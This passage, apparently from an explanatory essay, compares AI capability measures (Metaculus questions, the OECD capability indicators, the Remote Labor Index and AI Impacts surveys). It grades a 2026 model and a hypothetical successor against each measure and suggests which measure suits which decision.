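This is at least twenty years later than Metaculus' date for a system that also has to build a car. The forecasters are different people, and the panel answered before the mathematical proofs of the autumn, but the gap is also partly due to the panel's much higher standard. Scoring well on a programming test is far easier than outperforming the best tenth of lawyers, architects and translators at nearly everything they do on a computer. How well a system must do its tasks can therefore matter more to the forecast than whether the tasks are physical.

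### Separate scales for handling and robots

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, rates AI's progress on nine scales in its AI Capability Indicators. It doesn't forecast a date for human-level AI. Seven of the scales cover mainly mental abilities: language, vision, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (with metacognition), and knowledge (with learning and memory). The other two are manipulation, which covers handling objects, and robotic intelligence, which covers robots' intelligence more broadly.

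Each scale has five levels. According to CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, level 1 covers tasks that, by wide agreement, existing AI can do, while level 5 means performing as well as people in real-world conditions. Large language models such as GPT-4o were rated level 3 for language. AI was rated level 2 for both manipulation and robotic intelligence.

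The OECD requires AI systems to perform a level's tasks "accurately and consistently" to reach that level. This is much stricter than Metaculus' requirement of a single demonstration. Under the OECD's rule, a robot that turned a sock inside out in half its attempts would get no credit for that skill, and building one model car would be very little evidence that a robot could do so consistently.

The main weakness of the ratings is their age. The OECD finalised them in November 2024, so they do not cover the robots that learned household tasks in 2025 or anything AI did in 2026. It published the indicators in beta form and expects to revise them. A five-level scale would also miss much of the progress between levels, since a robot could go from folding towels slowly to folding them quickly without moving up a level.

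The OECD has since applied the indicators to jobs. Its 2026 exposure measure compares what AI can do with what each occupation requires on the same nine scales and expresses the difference as an AI Capability Gap Index, as Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes. Because the scales are separate, the OECD (2026) could identify some occupations as most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others as most exposed to robotics and machine vision.

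### Work that needs only a computer

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that people had done remotely for pay, so it leaves out all physical work. An agent gets the same brief as the human professional, and evaluators judge whether a client would find its work at least as good. The score is the percentage of projects on which the agent succeeds.

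When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new best score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, more than sixteen times as high as the first. It reported about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Even a perfect score would not be evidence that AI could clean, nurse or build. Nor would it show that AI could do every office job, because freelance clients tend to buy self-contained projects, while an office manager also has to remember last month's argument about the budget and notice that a colleague is struggling. But the index does show that AI can lag far behind people even when the work involves no physical tasks, since models that could prove major theorems still failed at most of these projects.

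### One system under every instrument

GPT-6 Astra is a useful system to grade because researchers have tested it on both intellectual and physical work. It has a score on the Remote Labor Index and has controlled a robot that threw away rubbish and took a cup from a cabinet. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical successor that does everything people do at a computer, better and more cheaply than the best professionals, but can't control a robot.

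| Instrument | GPT-6 Astra, late 2026 | Imagined successor with no physical skill |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, every task | Not there | Not there |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Not there | Not there |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Possible, but unproven | Passes |
| Metaculus, general | Not there | Fails only on the car |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Not there | Passes |
| OECD indicators | No published rating | At or near the top of the mental scales, bottom on manipulation and robotic intelligence |
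| Remote Labor Index | About 21% | About 100% |

Where nobody has run the full test, these verdicts on Astra are estimates. Astra has not done anything with a robot as intricate as building a model car. It fell short on almost four in five projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it is very unlikely to outperform top professionals on 90 percent of the tasks in every office job.

Astra therefore falls short of human level whether or not physical work counts, except perhaps under Metaculus' weaker question. These results suggest that more than robotics separates the AI of late 2026 from human level. Whether physical work counts matters far more for the successor. It would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI and could get full marks on a cognition-only score, but because it couldn't fold a shirt, it would not meet AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence.

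The successor would get partial credit on Nilsson's employment test but not under the two AI Impacts definitions, because a machine fails those if it is missing a single task or occupation.

### Which instrument for which decision

A company deciding whether to give its freelance design or data work to an AI system should look at the Remote Labor Index and preferably run a trial on its own projects. It doesn't need to wait until robots can assemble cars. The index is a poor guide for a hospital, where even administrative staff may spend part of the day on the wards.

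The OECD's exposure measure is the most suitable for a government planning training and employment services, provided the OECD updates the ratings. Translators may need help years before packers do, and the separate scales can show which abilities are improving. The government would still need forecasts from elsewhere, because the indicators describe present abilities but not how fast they are changing.

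People planning for the risks of AI that does research or runs companies by itself are better served by a definition that excludes physical work, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's. A definition that required robots might not be met until years after the danger began. Even the Institute's standard may be too high to serve as a warning, because AI could transform research while still failing at some other office job.

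AI Impacts' question about all occupations is the closest match for treasury officials who want to know when human labour might become unnecessary. They should plan for the whole range of answers, from a 10 percent chance by 2037 to a 50 percent chance by 2116.

Metaculus' general question is best for settling an argument about dates, because it has concrete requirements and will eventually have an answer. A care home choosing a robot should instead ask how often the robot has folded sheets, opened doors and helped people out of bed in other care homes, and how often staff had to step in.
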